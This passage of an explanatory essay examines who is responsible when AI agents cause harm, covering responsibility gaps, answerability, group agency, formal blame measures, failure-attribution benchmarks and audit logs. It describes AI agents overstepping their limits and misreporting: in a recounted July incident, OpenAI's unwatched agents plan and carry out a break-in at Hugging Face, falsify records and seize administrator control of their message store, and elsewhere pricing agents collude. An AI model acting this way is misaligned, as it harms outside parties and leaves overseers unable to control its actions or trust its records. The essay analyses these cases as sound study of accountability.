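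Agents can also worsen the ordinary version of the problem by scattering the evidence. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, lists six kinds of record that an investigator needs to reconstruct an automated decision. A system of fixed rules fully provides five of them by its nature, while a system of agents that delegate to one another provides none. This is one researcher's analysis, not a measurement, and it may be too pessimistic, since the investigators at OpenAI eventually traced nearly every message in their sample to its likely sender.

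### Looking for fault further back

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that responsibility gaps are impossible. By definition, a gap exists when an artificial agent does something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. Nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so it must be possible to blame someone. The definition therefore contradicts itself.

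The argument's weak point is its claim that nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. A man who has gambled away the money he owes seems to have a reason to repay it, even though he can't. Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only one way of describing the problem. The supplier's workers could drop the word "fitting" and say that they have suffered a serious harm and have nobody to blame, whereas they would have had someone to blame if one person had done it deliberately. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call this comparison a mistake, because software that lacks moral agency is more like a young child than an adult, and nobody thinks that something is missing when a young child escapes blame.

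Their explanation of why people believe in responsibility gaps is more useful. People tend to assume that a terrible outcome must be somebody's fault, although some are accidents. They also look for fault too close to the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but he could have decided earlier not to drive. Sometimes the earlier fault is someone else's. If a machine injures a worker because safety officers never installed a guard, the officers are to blame even if they were nowhere near the accident. Someone who uses an agent to escape blame is likewise to blame for arranging things that way.

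Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would replace the idea of a responsibility gap with that of a control gap. An agent has a control gap when it has too little control over its actions to keep the risk to others acceptable. The acceptable risk may be lower for a machine than for a person, since people forgive human weaknesses that a machine need not have. A control gap can exist long before anything goes wrong, and the people who build, run or regulate the agent have a duty to close it. They might give an operator real power to intervene, put technical barriers around the agent, or restrict where it can be used.

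This fits the July attack well. OpenAI's agents could reach other companies' computers, no one was watching the agents, and their hacking filters were switched off. OpenAI could have changed all of these conditions.

The idea of a control gap is harder to apply to the ruined supplier. An agent that sometimes cancels an order poses almost no risk by itself, so none of the 100 had a control gap. The danger came from the combination, which nobody designed. If one vendor had sold all the agents, it could have simulated them together and noticed the danger, and it would be reasonable to say it had a duty to do so. If they came from 100 vendors, only a regulator or a trade association could have looked at them all. But a regulator that had no reason to expect such a run did nothing wrong by not preventing it. Looking for control gaps helps show who should act next time, but it may not identify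 anyone to blame for this bankruptcy.

### Treating tools as agents

One can also resist the argument by denying that the software acted in the morally relevant sense. On this view, a gap in responsibility appears only when people credit the software with an action, as if it were a person, and then notice that it cannot bear blame because it is a tool.

If they treated the software consistently, there would be no gap in responsibility. If it is a tool, only people acted, and the ordinary questions apply to them, such as whether the manager had a duty to check the settings, whether the vendor should have warned its customers, and whether the workers have a claim against anyone. If software one day became a full agent, it could be held responsible itself.

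The supplier's case supports this view. If each owner had instead left a clerk written instructions to cancel the order once a certain number of other firms had done so, the supplier would still have closed. Nobody would have thought the instructions created a gap in responsibility. People would have called it a run on a supplier and asked whether any of the owners had behaved badly. Imagining written instructions in place of the software is a good way to check whether a puzzle about responsibility has anything to do with AI.

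The substitution works less well for the July attack, because no one at OpenAI told the agents to break into Hugging Face, or would have. The agents came up with that plan themselves. The ordinary questions about OpenAI's staff still make sense, but a description that mentions only people and tools would leave out much of what explains the attack.

The answer to every one of the ordinary questions might also be no. In that case the workers still have nobody to blame, which is what many people mean by a responsibility gap. The reply explains the gap but may not close it.

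### Answering without fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that AI creates too much responsibility, not too little. He means a kind of responsibility he calls answerability. Someone is answerable for a harm if others can rightly ask her to explain and justify what she did. In his view, she is answerable even if she is not at fault, as long as she helped to cause the harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

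The main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every care runs over a child. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. He owes them an answer, even if he can say only that he did his best and could not prevent it.

Kiener defends this with an idea from John Gardner, a philosopher of law, who held that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. If a mother had reason to take her children to the beach today and didn't, she now has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. Likewise, the driver had reason to avoid hitting anyone, and answering to the parents is part of the next best thing he can do.

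Kiener does not claim that this settles the matter. David Shoemaker, who also writes about answerability, denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about his judgement. Someone could also agree that the driver should speak to the parents but see this as a matter of decency rather than responsibility.

If Kiener is right, the engineers, testers, designers, safety consultants and owner of a self-driving car could all be answerable for a crash, and the number of people involved would not reduce each person's responsibility. If two people push a car off a cliff together, for example, each is fully responsible, though not solely responsible.

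This view has a surprising result in the case of the ruined supplier. If the supplier was already beyond saving after 80 cancellations, the last 20 did not contribute to its ruin. Kiener holds that people are not answerable for a harm they would have caused if others had not caused it first. So 20 owners would not be answerable, although they gave their agents the same kind of instruction as the rest. This is uncomfortable, but luck plays the same part in the driver's case, since an equally careful driver may never hit anyone.

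The other 80 may not be answerable either. Drivers must take care not to hit people, but customers are normally free to take their business elsewhere, even if the supplier suffers. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses AI must guard against the normal risks of that activity. It is hard to say whether a run on a supplier is a normal risk of automated purchasing if none has happened before. After the first few runs, that would be hard to deny. The obligation is clearer from the start for the glove sellers whose agents colluded, because sellers should not join in fixing prices. A seller whose agent did so would owe her customers an answer, however careful she had been.

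Kiener sees a practical dilemma when many people are answerable. Nobody has the means to question all of them, and it would be unfair to pick a few arbitrarily. He suggests that some could volunteer, since it isn't unjust to hold someone to a responsibility she has agreed to take. The dilemma may be milder than he thinks. Eighty firms could reply in writing or through a trade association, and it wouldn't be arbitrary to begin with those that did most to cause the harm.

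Trystan Goetze reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning in 2022. He argued that designers of autonomous systems are "morally entangled" with them and must take responsibility for the harm the systems do, even if the designers are not to blame. Similarly, a parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window apologises and offers to pay, even if she had supervised the child properly.

This avoids the doubt about obligation, since a creator's tie to her agent doesn't depend on any duty to the supplier. But the tie is to her own agent, and no one created the run of cancellations. Each owner could answer for her agent's one cancellation, which was harmless in itself. She would have to answer for the bankruptcy only if the entanglement extended to everything her agent took part in. Perhaps it does to some degree. If a child was one of 20 who wrecked a bus shelter, a good parent would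 not say that her child only broke one pane, but she would not expect to pay for the whole shelter either.

### Whether the group could be responsible

If no individual person or agent is to blame, perhaps the group is. People already blame companies, sometimes without blaming any particular employee. Christian List and Philip Pettit gave the best-known defence of this practice in *Group Agency* (2011).

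On their account, a group is an agent if it has beliefs and aims and can act on both reasonably consistently. It is responsible for what it does only if it also faces a choice between better and worse options, can understand and judge what is at stake, and controls which option it takes.

List and Pettit use a problem called the discursive dilemma to show that a group's views can differ from those of most of its members. Suppose three directors of a distributor are deciding whether to cancel an order. They agree that the firm should cancel if, and only if, the supplier is close to failing and its failure would hurt the firm.

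| | Is the supplier close to failing? | Would its failure hurt us? | Should we cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ben** | Yes | No | No |
| **Carla** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. By two votes to one, the firm believes everything that would justify cancelling and also believes that it should not cancel. To act consistently, it needs a method other than majority voting on every question. It could vote only on the first two questions and let those answers determine the third. It would then cancel, although two of its three directors oppose cancelling.

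Adding a third condition can lead the firm to cancel even though every director thinks it shouldn't. If cancelling requires all three conditions to be true, and each director doubts a different one, a majority still accepts each condition. If the supplier asks why the firm cancelled, no director can answer with her own reasoning, because the reasoning that led to the decision was the firm's.

The agents on the message board in July had some features of a group agent. They divided up the work, kept rules about ownership and objections, and sometimes let one another veto a plan. But they had no procedure for combining their opinions into a single view. When one agent vetoed the plan to trick a researcher, the others did not have to decide whether the same objection applied to breaking into a company's servers, though a group with consistent views would have had to.

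The board also had no fixed membership, no money or reputation to lose, and no one who could speak for it afterwards. A company that does wrong can dismiss its managers, pay its victims and change its rules, but most of the agents on the board had stopped running within a few days. The 100 purchasing agents were even less of a group, since they only counted one another's cancellations.

The philosopher David Copp offers another reason to blame groups. He finds it implausible that no one is to blame when a group has done something seriously wrong and all its members have good excuses, so he concludes that the group itself must be a moral agent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that the group might instead be exempt from blame, as a young child is. A group that can respond only to its own advantage does not become able to respond to moral reasons just because people need someone to blame. The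 objection seems right, and it counts against blaming the board merely because blaming individuals is difficult.

A developer could make a group of agents more like a company by giving it a voting procedure, a permanent record of its decisions and a fund to pay for damage. But the people in a company can understand moral reasons, and these features would not show whether even one software agent can.

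### A claimed proof that accountability must fail

In the preprint *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) claim to have proved that once agents are autonomous enough, nobody can assign responsibility in a way that meets four minimal conditions. The paper concerns people and software that influence one another in a loop. In one example, a diagnostic program informs a program that recommends treatments, a doctor reviews the recommendation, and her updates go back to the diagnostic program.

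The four conditions, or axioms, treat responsibility for an outcome as a set of shares.

1. *Attributability*: only those whose actions affected the outcome can have a share.
2. *Foreseeability*: nobody's share can be larger than the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
3. *Non-vacuity*: at least one share must be larger than some minimum.
4. *Completeness*: the shares must add up to 1.

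Tibebu and Shemtaga measure a program's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of hers. Let *a* be the lowest autonomy of any program in the loop, and *n* the number of people and programs in it. They argue that no member of the loop can foresee its outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*. By the second axiom, no share can be larger than this. By the first, only the loop's members can have a share in an outcome that arises within it. The shares can therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*), and this is less than the required 1 whenever

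*a* > 1 − 1/*n*.

With three members, the limit on *a* is about 0.667. In an example about a trading firm, *a* is 0.621, so the shares can total up to 1.137 and all the axioms can hold. If *a* rises to 0.7, the shares can total at most 0.9, and at least a tenth of the responsibility can't be assigned to any member. The proof doesn't use the third axiom.

Most critics would reject the fourth axiom. If two people can each be fully responsible for pushing a car off a cliff, responsibility does not come in shares of a fixed total, so no responsibility is left over when the shares add up to less than 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the axiom partly by citing a legal doctrine under which each of several defendants can be liable for the whole harm, but that doctrine fits the critics' view better than theirs. The axiom also requires someone to be responsible for every outcome, which rules out accidents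 by assumption.

The second axiom is doubtful too. Someone who fires a gun into the air over a crowd, with a 5% chance of killing somebody, is more than 5% responsible if a person dies. The second and fourth axioms also conflict even when no AI is involved, so autonomy is not the source of the conflict. Suppose the careful lorry driver had a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a child that morning. The second axiom limits his share of the responsibility to a millionth, and the fourth requires the shares to add up to 1. Both can't hold unless other people could foresee the accident far better than he could.

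It also matters who can have a share of the responsibility. The model gives shares to the programs and to people who act in or around the loop, such as doctors and traders. It leaves out the developers who built the programs, even though they shaped everything the programs do. In the medical example, *a* is 0.175, so the doctor's share is at most 0.825 and the programs must have the rest. This is a strange result if software can't be responsible for anything.

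The main proof also has a gap because it leaves out how likely the outcome is in general, which one step in the appendix allows for. A supervisor's beliefs are a poor guide to what an autonomous program will do, but an outcome can still be easy to foresee because it is common. If 95% of such loops ended in a crash, anyone who knew this could foresee a crash with 95% confidence, however autonomous the programs were.

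Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions. They acknowledge that this confirms only that the model is internally consistent. They also note the impossibility disappears if the first axiom requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, an idea they connect with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics.

Even if the proof were sound, it would not apply to the July message board, because a loop must contain at least one person. The formula also sets the limit on autonomy at 0.5 for a loop of two and 0.9 for a loop of ten, so responsibility becomes easier to assign as more parties join. This is odd, because the problem of many hands suggests it should become harder.

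### What turns on the dispute

The supplier's former workers might want someone to blame, an explanation and an apology, money, or assurance that the same thing won't happen to others. The dispute differs depending on which of these they want.

Blame requires fault, and in this case there may be none. People may still strongly want to punish someone for a harm that a machine has done, even though no one deserves it. John Danaher has called this a "retribution gap". The employee who typed in the threshold could then end up in the moral crumple zone, blamed for a harm they had little control over.

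A person can explain a harm, or apologise for it as the lorry driver might, without being at fault. Kiener suggests that if people had a fair practice of answering to one another, they would need blame only where the answers revealed a fault. He may be too optimistic. A firm that expects only to explain itself has less reason to spend money on testing than one that expects people to look for its mistakes.

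The workers could receive money without anyone settling who was at fault. If they lost $1 million in wages altogether, the 100 buyers could cover it by each paying $10,000 into a fund. The buyers might prefer this to a long argument about whose agent contributed most to the harm. Someone would still have to justify charging the buyers rather than taxpayers.

Preventing such harm depends on whoever can foresee how the agents will behave together and can change that behavior. This could be a vendor, a marketplace operator or a regulator, and it may have had no part in causing the harm.

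There is a good case for holding OpenAI responsible in every sense for the July attack, because it ran the tests, missed the warnings, and could explain and apologise, pay, and change its systems. In the case of the ruined supplier, it might be that nobody is to blame, the 100 buyers should explain and apologise, a shared fund should pay, and a regulator should make the necessary changes.

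## How can responsibility be divided in a particular case?

Computer scientists have proposed ways to calculate how much each of several people and agents contributed to a harm. Their methods measure causal responsibility, which is the part someone played in bringing about an outcome, whether or not they were at fault. The careful lorry driver, for example, was causally responsible for the child's death but not to blame for it.

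### The counterfactual test

The simplest way to find out whether an act caused a harm is to ask whether the harm would have happened without it. This counterfactual test works for the lorry driver, but it can fail when more agents take part than were needed to cause the harm.

Suppose that five agents can each join an attack on a company's server, and the attack succeeds if at least three join. If exactly three join, the attack would have failed had any one of them stayed out, so each is a cause. If all five join, the attack would have succeeded even if one of them had stayed out, so by the counterfactual test none of them caused it.

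Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this result by also considering what would have happened in different circumstances. If any two of the five agents had stayed out, the attack would have depended on each of the other three, so all five are causes. The legal test that Porter and colleagues borrow gives the same result, because each agent is a necessary part of some group of three that was large enough for the attack. But both tests only determine whether an agent is a cause, so they don't distinguish an indispensable agent from one that the others could have done without.

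### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on this agent. If exactly three agents join the attack, the outcome already depends on each of them, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If four join, one other agent would have had to stay out, so k is 1 and each has a degree of 1/2. If all five join, k is 2 and each has a degree of 1/3. An agent that stays out has a degree of 0.

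If the case also includes an operator who could have stopped the run but didn't, her degree of responsibility is 1 whether three agents join or five, because stopping the run would have prevented the attack either way.

The degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1. In the smaller attack, the three agents' degrees add up to 3, not counting the operator's. This avoids Tibebu and Shemtaga's axiom that shares must have a fixed total.

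Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. But under this measure, an agent can reduce its degree of responsibility for an attack from 1 to 1/3 by recruiting two more agents, even though most people would think worse of an attacker who recruited accomplices.

The degree of responsibility makes more sense as a guide to prevention. A degree of 1/3 means that keeping this agent out would have prevented the attack only if two others had also stayed out. Someone with a degree of 1, such as the operator, could have prevented the attack alone.

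Many agents have this power in the case of the ruined supplier. Suppose again that the supplier was beyond saving after 80 cancellations. If any of the first 80 agents had kept its order, the later agents would not have reached their thresholds, and the supplier would have survived. So each of those 80 agents has a degree of 1, even though its setting looked ordinary. The last 20 have a degree of 0, if the model includes the fact that the supplier was already ruined when they cancelled.

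### Beliefs and blame

None of the supplier's customers knew how much depended on her agent. Chockler and Halpern account for such ignorance by defining a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person would have expected to have, given what she believed before she acted. It is the average of her degrees of responsibility in all the possible situations, weighted by the probability she gave to each situation.

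Suppose the operator thought there was a 20% chance that the attack would succeed unless she stopped the run. Her degree of responsibility would be 1 if she was right about that danger, and 0 if the attack would have failed anyway, since there would be no successful attack for her to be responsible for. Her degree of blame is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0, or 0.2.

An agent's degree of blame can differ from its degree of responsibility. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks the live bullets are equally likely to be in any of the rifles, each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

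The result depends on which beliefs go into the calculation. If a doctor doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure and a patient dies from it, his degree of blame is 0 based on his own beliefs. If the danger was well documented, a lawyer could argue that the court should use the beliefs the doctor should have had, which would make his degree of blame high. Similarly, if the operator would have put the chance of an attack at 90% after reading the alert properly, her degree of blame on that basis is 0.9, but the formula doesn't determine how carefully she should have read it.

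A degree of blame of 0.2 also doesn't mean that the operator is a fifth as blameworthy as someone who was certain. By this measure, the person who fired a gun over a crowd would have a degree of blame of only 0.05. The operator's blameworthiness also depends on what she would have lost by stopping. If she could have paused a routine test without losing anything, ignoring a 20% chance of a serious attack was reckless. If the agents were running a hospital's ventilators, it may have been right to let them continue.

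### Shares of a fixed total

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a fixed total among the participants. If the five agents join the attack one at a time, the third to join makes it succeed and gets all the responsibility for that order of joining. An agent's Shapley value is its average share over all possible orders. Each agent comes third in a fifth of them, so each gets 1/5 of the responsibility.

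We can include the operator by treating her failure to stop the run as another contribution. If all five agents join, her contribution completes the attack whenever at least three agents come before her, which happens in half of the possible orders. She therefore gets half of the responsibility, and the agents share the rest.

| | Three agents join | Five agents join |
|---|---|---|
| **Degree of responsibility: each agent that joins** | 1 | 1/3 |
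| **Degree of responsibility: operator** | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value: each agent that joins** | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| **Shapley value: operator** | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Her Shapley value is higher when five agents join because the attack could then have happened even if any two of them had not joined, but not if she had acted.

Shapley values also reflect how many ways someone could have made a difference. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises the degree of responsibility for ignoring this. Suppose a company will stop a test only if its engineer and at least one of two managers ask it to, and none of the three does. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one other person would also have had to ask. But the engineer could have stopped the test with either manager, whereas each manager needed the engineer, so the Shapley value gives the engineer 2/3 and each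 manager 1/6.

Fixed shares are convenient for dividing a bill, such as the cost of compensating the supplier's workers. But counting another participant can reduce everyone else's share. Including the operator halves the share of each of the five agents, from 1/5 to 1/10, even though the agents' actions have not changed.

### Duty, intention and skill

Anyone who could have prevented a harm alone has a degree of responsibility of 1, whether or not preventing it was their job. In the attack on the server, this includes the operator, but also a cleaner who could have unplugged the machine and a user whose exposed password the attackers needed. Both this measure and the Shapley value are limited because they consider only what people could have changed, not what they ought to have done.

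Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, discusses a refinement that accounts for what is normal, since this affects what people call a cause. If operators normally stop suspicious runs and cleaners don't normally unplug servers, it is more natural to say that the operator's inaction caused the attack than that the cleaner's did. This captures part of the idea of duty, but normal conduct can still be wrong, as when operators in a careless company normally ignore alerts.

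An agent's intentions don't affect its degree of responsibility either. An agent that joined to steal data has the same degree as one tricked into joining by another agent. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions. They give the example of President Truman, who was partly responsible for the deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. To judge whether he acted wrongly, one would also have to consider what else he could have done and what would have followed.

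An agent's skill affects its degree of responsibility only if the model of the case includes that skill. Suppose one of the five agents wrote the program that broke into the server, and the others only ran it. If the model includes only who joined the attack, the agent that wrote the program has the same degree of responsibility as the others. If the model also includes the fact that no attack was possible without the program, that agent has a degree of 1 even when all five join.

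Small modelling decisions can therefore change an agent's degree of responsibility. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if the model allows for Billy missing, and 1/2 if it assumes he never misses.

A much simpler approach is to hold whoever accepts a request responsible for what follows, because a recipient can refuse. Burgess (2026) defends a rule of this kind in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* and holds an agent's owner ultimately responsible for the agent. Under this rule, the agents that accepted the July coordinator's assignments would be responsible for them. But the coordinator also chose to send hundreds of assignments, and that choice may have made more difference than any single acceptance.

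### Ability and chance

In the attack on the server, the agents' choices determine the outcome. With physical machines, luck and ability also affect it. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) adapts the Shapley value to such cases.

In Mu and Najib's example, two driverless cars approach a junction in the snow and will crash unless at least one stops. Car A has a 20% chance of failing to stop when it brakes, and car B has a 60% chance. If both brake, the chance of a crash is therefore 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. If neither brakes, a crash is certain, and Mu and Najib hold the cars responsible only for the part of that risk that braking would have avoided, which is 100% − 12%, or 88%.

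Responsibility can be divided between the cars by calculating how much each car's failure to brake added to the risk of a crash. If B brakes, A's failure to brake raises the risk from 12% to 60%. If B doesn't, A's failure raises it from 20% to 100%. A's share is the average of these two increases, 0.48 and 0.80, which is 0.64. The same calculation gives B 0.24. A bears more responsibility because it was better able to stop.

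This is reasonable if both cars had to make do with the brakes they had, but it means a maker could reduce its car's responsibility by fitting worse brakes. If B had no working brakes, its share would fall to 0 and A's would be 0.8. To correct this, the calculation would have to include the maker's earlier choice of brakes. Mu and Najib say they aren't trying to formalise moral responsibility.

They also consider agents that take their own share of responsibility into account when choosing what to do. An agent trying to keep its share low would have a reason to brake, because neither car has any responsibility for a crash if both brake.

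Exact calculations become impractical for large groups because the method compares what happens with and without each agent for every possible group of the others. Five agents form 32 groups, counting the empty one, but for 1,200 agents the number of groups has 362 digits. An investigation as large as the one in July would have to use approximations or treat many agents as interchangeable.

### Robots that block one another

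Robots can also affect one another without crashing, by getting in the way. Suppose a delivery robot and a pedestrian each block the same two steps that a second pedestrian could have taken. A measure applied to each of them separately would show that neither restricted her, because if only one moved aside, the other would still block those steps.

George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps in Spatial Interactions*, solve this by measuring the effect of groups. They count the moves that a person or robot could have made if everyone in the group had stood still, and calculate what fraction of these the group took away. If the second pedestrian would have had ten possible moves but has only eight, the robot and the other pedestrian together score 0.2, although each scores 0 alone.

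George and colleagues then rank the participants in tiers. The first tier contains individuals and small groups that restrict someone without help from others. Later tiers add those whose influence appears only in combination with earlier ones. They tested this in simulations of eight agents moving around a grid, where the group measure identified influences that the individual measure missed.

The results depend on what we assume the agents should have done instead. In all their simulations, George and colleagues compare what the agents did with standing still, but a driverless car that stands still on a motorway can be more dangerous than one that keeps moving. The measure can use other standards, such as rules of the road, but someone has to decide what those rules are.

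### Finding the cause in a log

These calculations require knowing who did what and how many agents it took to cause the harm. Investigators usually have to work this out from logs.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can identify which agent caused a failure and at which step. To build their benchmark, Who&When, they collected 184 logs from 127 systems, each showing a group of agents failing to answer a question. Three experts labelled each log with the agent responsible and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. This took them about 84 hours, and each was unsure about 15–30% of the labels before they discussed them.

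The best method for identifying the responsible agent gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the whole log at once, and was right in 53.5% of cases. Another method, which showed the model one step at a time, was best at finding the decisive step, but succeeded in only 14.2% of cases. Random guesses would have found it in about 12%. For the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, the success rate was close to zero.

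More recent methods do better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps relied on the results of earlier ones, then traces the failure back through the map. In one log, an agent retrieved a table of films, a second agent overlooked one film when comparing two rankings, and the final answer was five films instead of six. The map helped trace the mistake to the comparison rather than the table or the final answer.

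In their own tests on Who&When, Deng and colleagues identified the right agent in up to 72.3% of cases and the exact step in up to 52.7%. Three current models did much worse when the team simply gave them the whole log at once, finding the right step only 15–18% of the time. Even with the best method, an investigator would name the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases.

Scores are higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. On a selection of its text logs, Deng and colleagues identified the correct agent 85.4% of the time and the correct step 80.3% of the time. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators took successful runs, inserted a mistake and kept only the runs that then failed. This makes the cause certain, but it can leave traces of the insertion. In runs by one of the agents, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that choosing the last step with any written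 reasoning identified the mistake 99.7% of the time, because inserting the mistake had removed all the reasoning after it. High scores on such runs are weak evidence that a method would work on a real failure.

Real failures also rarely result from a single error at a single step, according to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on groups of agents. *DoVer* (2025) observes that in Who&When, an agent may make several attempts at a task and go wrong differently in each, so it is ambiguous which step to blame. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats disagreement between human experts as useful information rather than as an error to remove.

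Choosing the earliest decisive mistake would be a poor way to divide responsibility for the attack on the server. Suppose the five agents join one after another. If correcting the first agent's mistake doesn't change what the other four do, the attack still succeeds, and the log contains no decisive mistake. If the correction also leads the later agents not to join, the first agent gets all the responsibility.

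The benchmarks are more useful for deciding what to repair. The methods Zhang and colleagues tested were often wrong about individual logs, but all of them correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in one system. A developer could sensibly improve that agent first. However, that agent may have done nothing wrong in the particular case that harmed someone.

### Records that investigators can use

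Better records would make some of these questions easier to answer. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of how well a system's records support an investigation. Attribution Completeness is the fraction of actions for which investigators can recover the full chain of responsibility. Attribution Chain Depth is the average length of the chains they recover.

Suppose one agent asks a second to look up a customer, and the second uses another company's software to get the data from an outside service, which returns private information. If the log records only the second agent's request to the service, the chain of requests is incomplete, and nobody can tell that the first agent started the task. A system's Attribution Completeness is 70% if investigators can recover full chains for seven of its ten actions.

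When agents act jointly, a single chain isn't enough. Nian and colleagues say investigators must then recover the relevant part of the network of interactions. For the July message board, this would include who assigned work to whom, whose discoveries others used, and whose objections they respected. Wijk and colleagues recovered much of this, but only after OpenAI gave them far more complete transcripts.

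The records also have to be trustworthy. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At the lowest, someone could change an entry without anyone noticing. At the second, the system only allows new entries, so nobody can delete or reorder old ones. At the third, a code links each entry to the others, so that a change breaks the links. At the highest, digital signatures let outsiders check the record without relying on the system that produced it. Such protection matters for agents like those in July, some of which falsified records and gained administrator control of the store where they left messages.

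Nian and colleagues found 617 security problems in six well-known open-source agent projects. These are evidence of weak security, which makes records easier to tamper with, but they don't show how often records are incomplete. In a separate test, checking each action before it ran and adding it to a tamper-evident record took a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which wouldn't noticeably slow most agents.

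Even a perfect record may not be enough to calculate a degree of responsibility. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the same log can support several explanations of a failure. A log of the attack on the server could show that all five agents joined without showing that three would have been enough. To find out, investigators would need to understand the server's defences or safely repeat the attack with fewer agents.

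## Can robots have obligations to humans and to one another?

The best-known list of duties for robots comes from fiction. Isaac Asimov introduced his three laws in the short story "Runaround" (1942), and Robohub's *A round up of robotics and AI ethics* credits him with establishing the idea that principles should govern robots. In short form, the laws are:

1. A robot may not injure a human, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
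2. A robot must obey human orders, unless this would break the first law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this would break the first or second law.

Many of Asimov's plots are about ways the laws can go wrong. In "The Evitable Conflict", the machines that run the world's economy interpret the first law as protecting humanity as a whole rather than each individual. Asimov later added a law, ranked above the other three, that forbids robots to harm humanity. As Robohub points out, this could permit a robot to harm one person for the good of everyone else.

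None of the laws mentions other robots. A robot could smash another without breaking any of them, as long as this hurt no human and disobeyed no order. The laws also give no guidance to a robot when another robot asks it for help.

### A law for robots among themselves

Ashrafian wrote his additional law to fill this gap. It covers what he calls AIonAI, or artificial intelligence acting on artificial intelligence. Under the law, all robots "endowed with comparable human reason and conscience" should treat each other "in a spirit of brotherhood".

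Ashrafian took most of the wording of his law from Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. His law has no equivalent of the article's declaration that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights.

In 2015, he gave two reasons for taking the subject seriously. It would be unreasonable for a robot to respect human rights and ignore the rights of another machine that can think and feel. And if people allowed such machines to commit injustices against each other, this would reflect badly on people, even if no human suffered. He compared allowing this to staging animal fights for entertainment. He called for an international charter for AI, modelled on the Universal Declaration, and suggested an annual prize for the AI with the most altruistic design.

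The law applies only to robots with something like human reason and conscience. On the prevailing view, no existing robot has a conscience, so the law currently applies to none of them. A robot with reason but no conscience would also be exempt, although people would most want to restrain that kind.

"Brotherhood" is also risky as the only standard. The agents on OpenAI's message board shared their discoveries, respected each other's files and sometimes risked their own results for the group. They would score well on brotherhood despite what they did to Hugging Face.

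### Robots on a battlefield

If a robot has duties to other robots, these may conflict with its duties to people. Ashrafian (2014) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Robot Responsibilities* that human needs should then come first.

He begins with a story about a war in which both sides use robots. The stronger side's robots defeat the enemy's combat robots and are about to take a piece of land that could end the war. Local children then attack them with projectiles, and some of the children are badly injured. The robots refuse to fight civilians and use their own resources to treat the children. Meanwhile, they lose control of the area, and the war goes on.

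Ashrafian asks whether the robots should have helped the children if many more people might die as a result. Asimov's first law can't settle this, because a robot would let humans come to harm either by ignoring the children or by letting the war continue.

Ashrafian doesn't discuss whether the robots in the story wronged the enemy robots they had just defeated. If the robots on both sides had reason and conscience, his law would seem to apply to them. He might reply that war is an exception, since his 2015 objection to making machines fight didn't cover legitimate warfare. But then the law would stop protecting robots as soon as their owners went to war.

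Ashrafian adapts the duties from two late-1990s declarations of human responsibilities. Everyone, human or artificial, would have a primary responsibility to treat humans humanely and a secondary responsibility to treat artificial individuals humanely where this doesn't conflict with the first. Robots would have to rank human safety above their own. They could not hold public office, own a business or make copies of themselves.

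Ashrafian compares this status to that of the *peregrini*, free foreigners in the Roman Empire who had the law's protection but fewer rights than citizens. In 212, the emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to all freeborn men in the empire, and Ashrafian thinks robots might one day move up in status in a similar way.

Rome didn't base the lesser rights of the *peregrini* on a lesser ability to reason. If robots have reason and conscience comparable to ours, someone needs to explain why their needs should always count for less than ours. If they don't, it is hard to see how they can have duties at all. Ashrafian's best reply is probably that he means the restrictions for an early period, when people can't yet be sure what they have made.

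### Agency without a mind

Everything so far assumes that a robot could be a moral agent, which Porter and colleagues deny because an AI system can't choose to act differently than it does.

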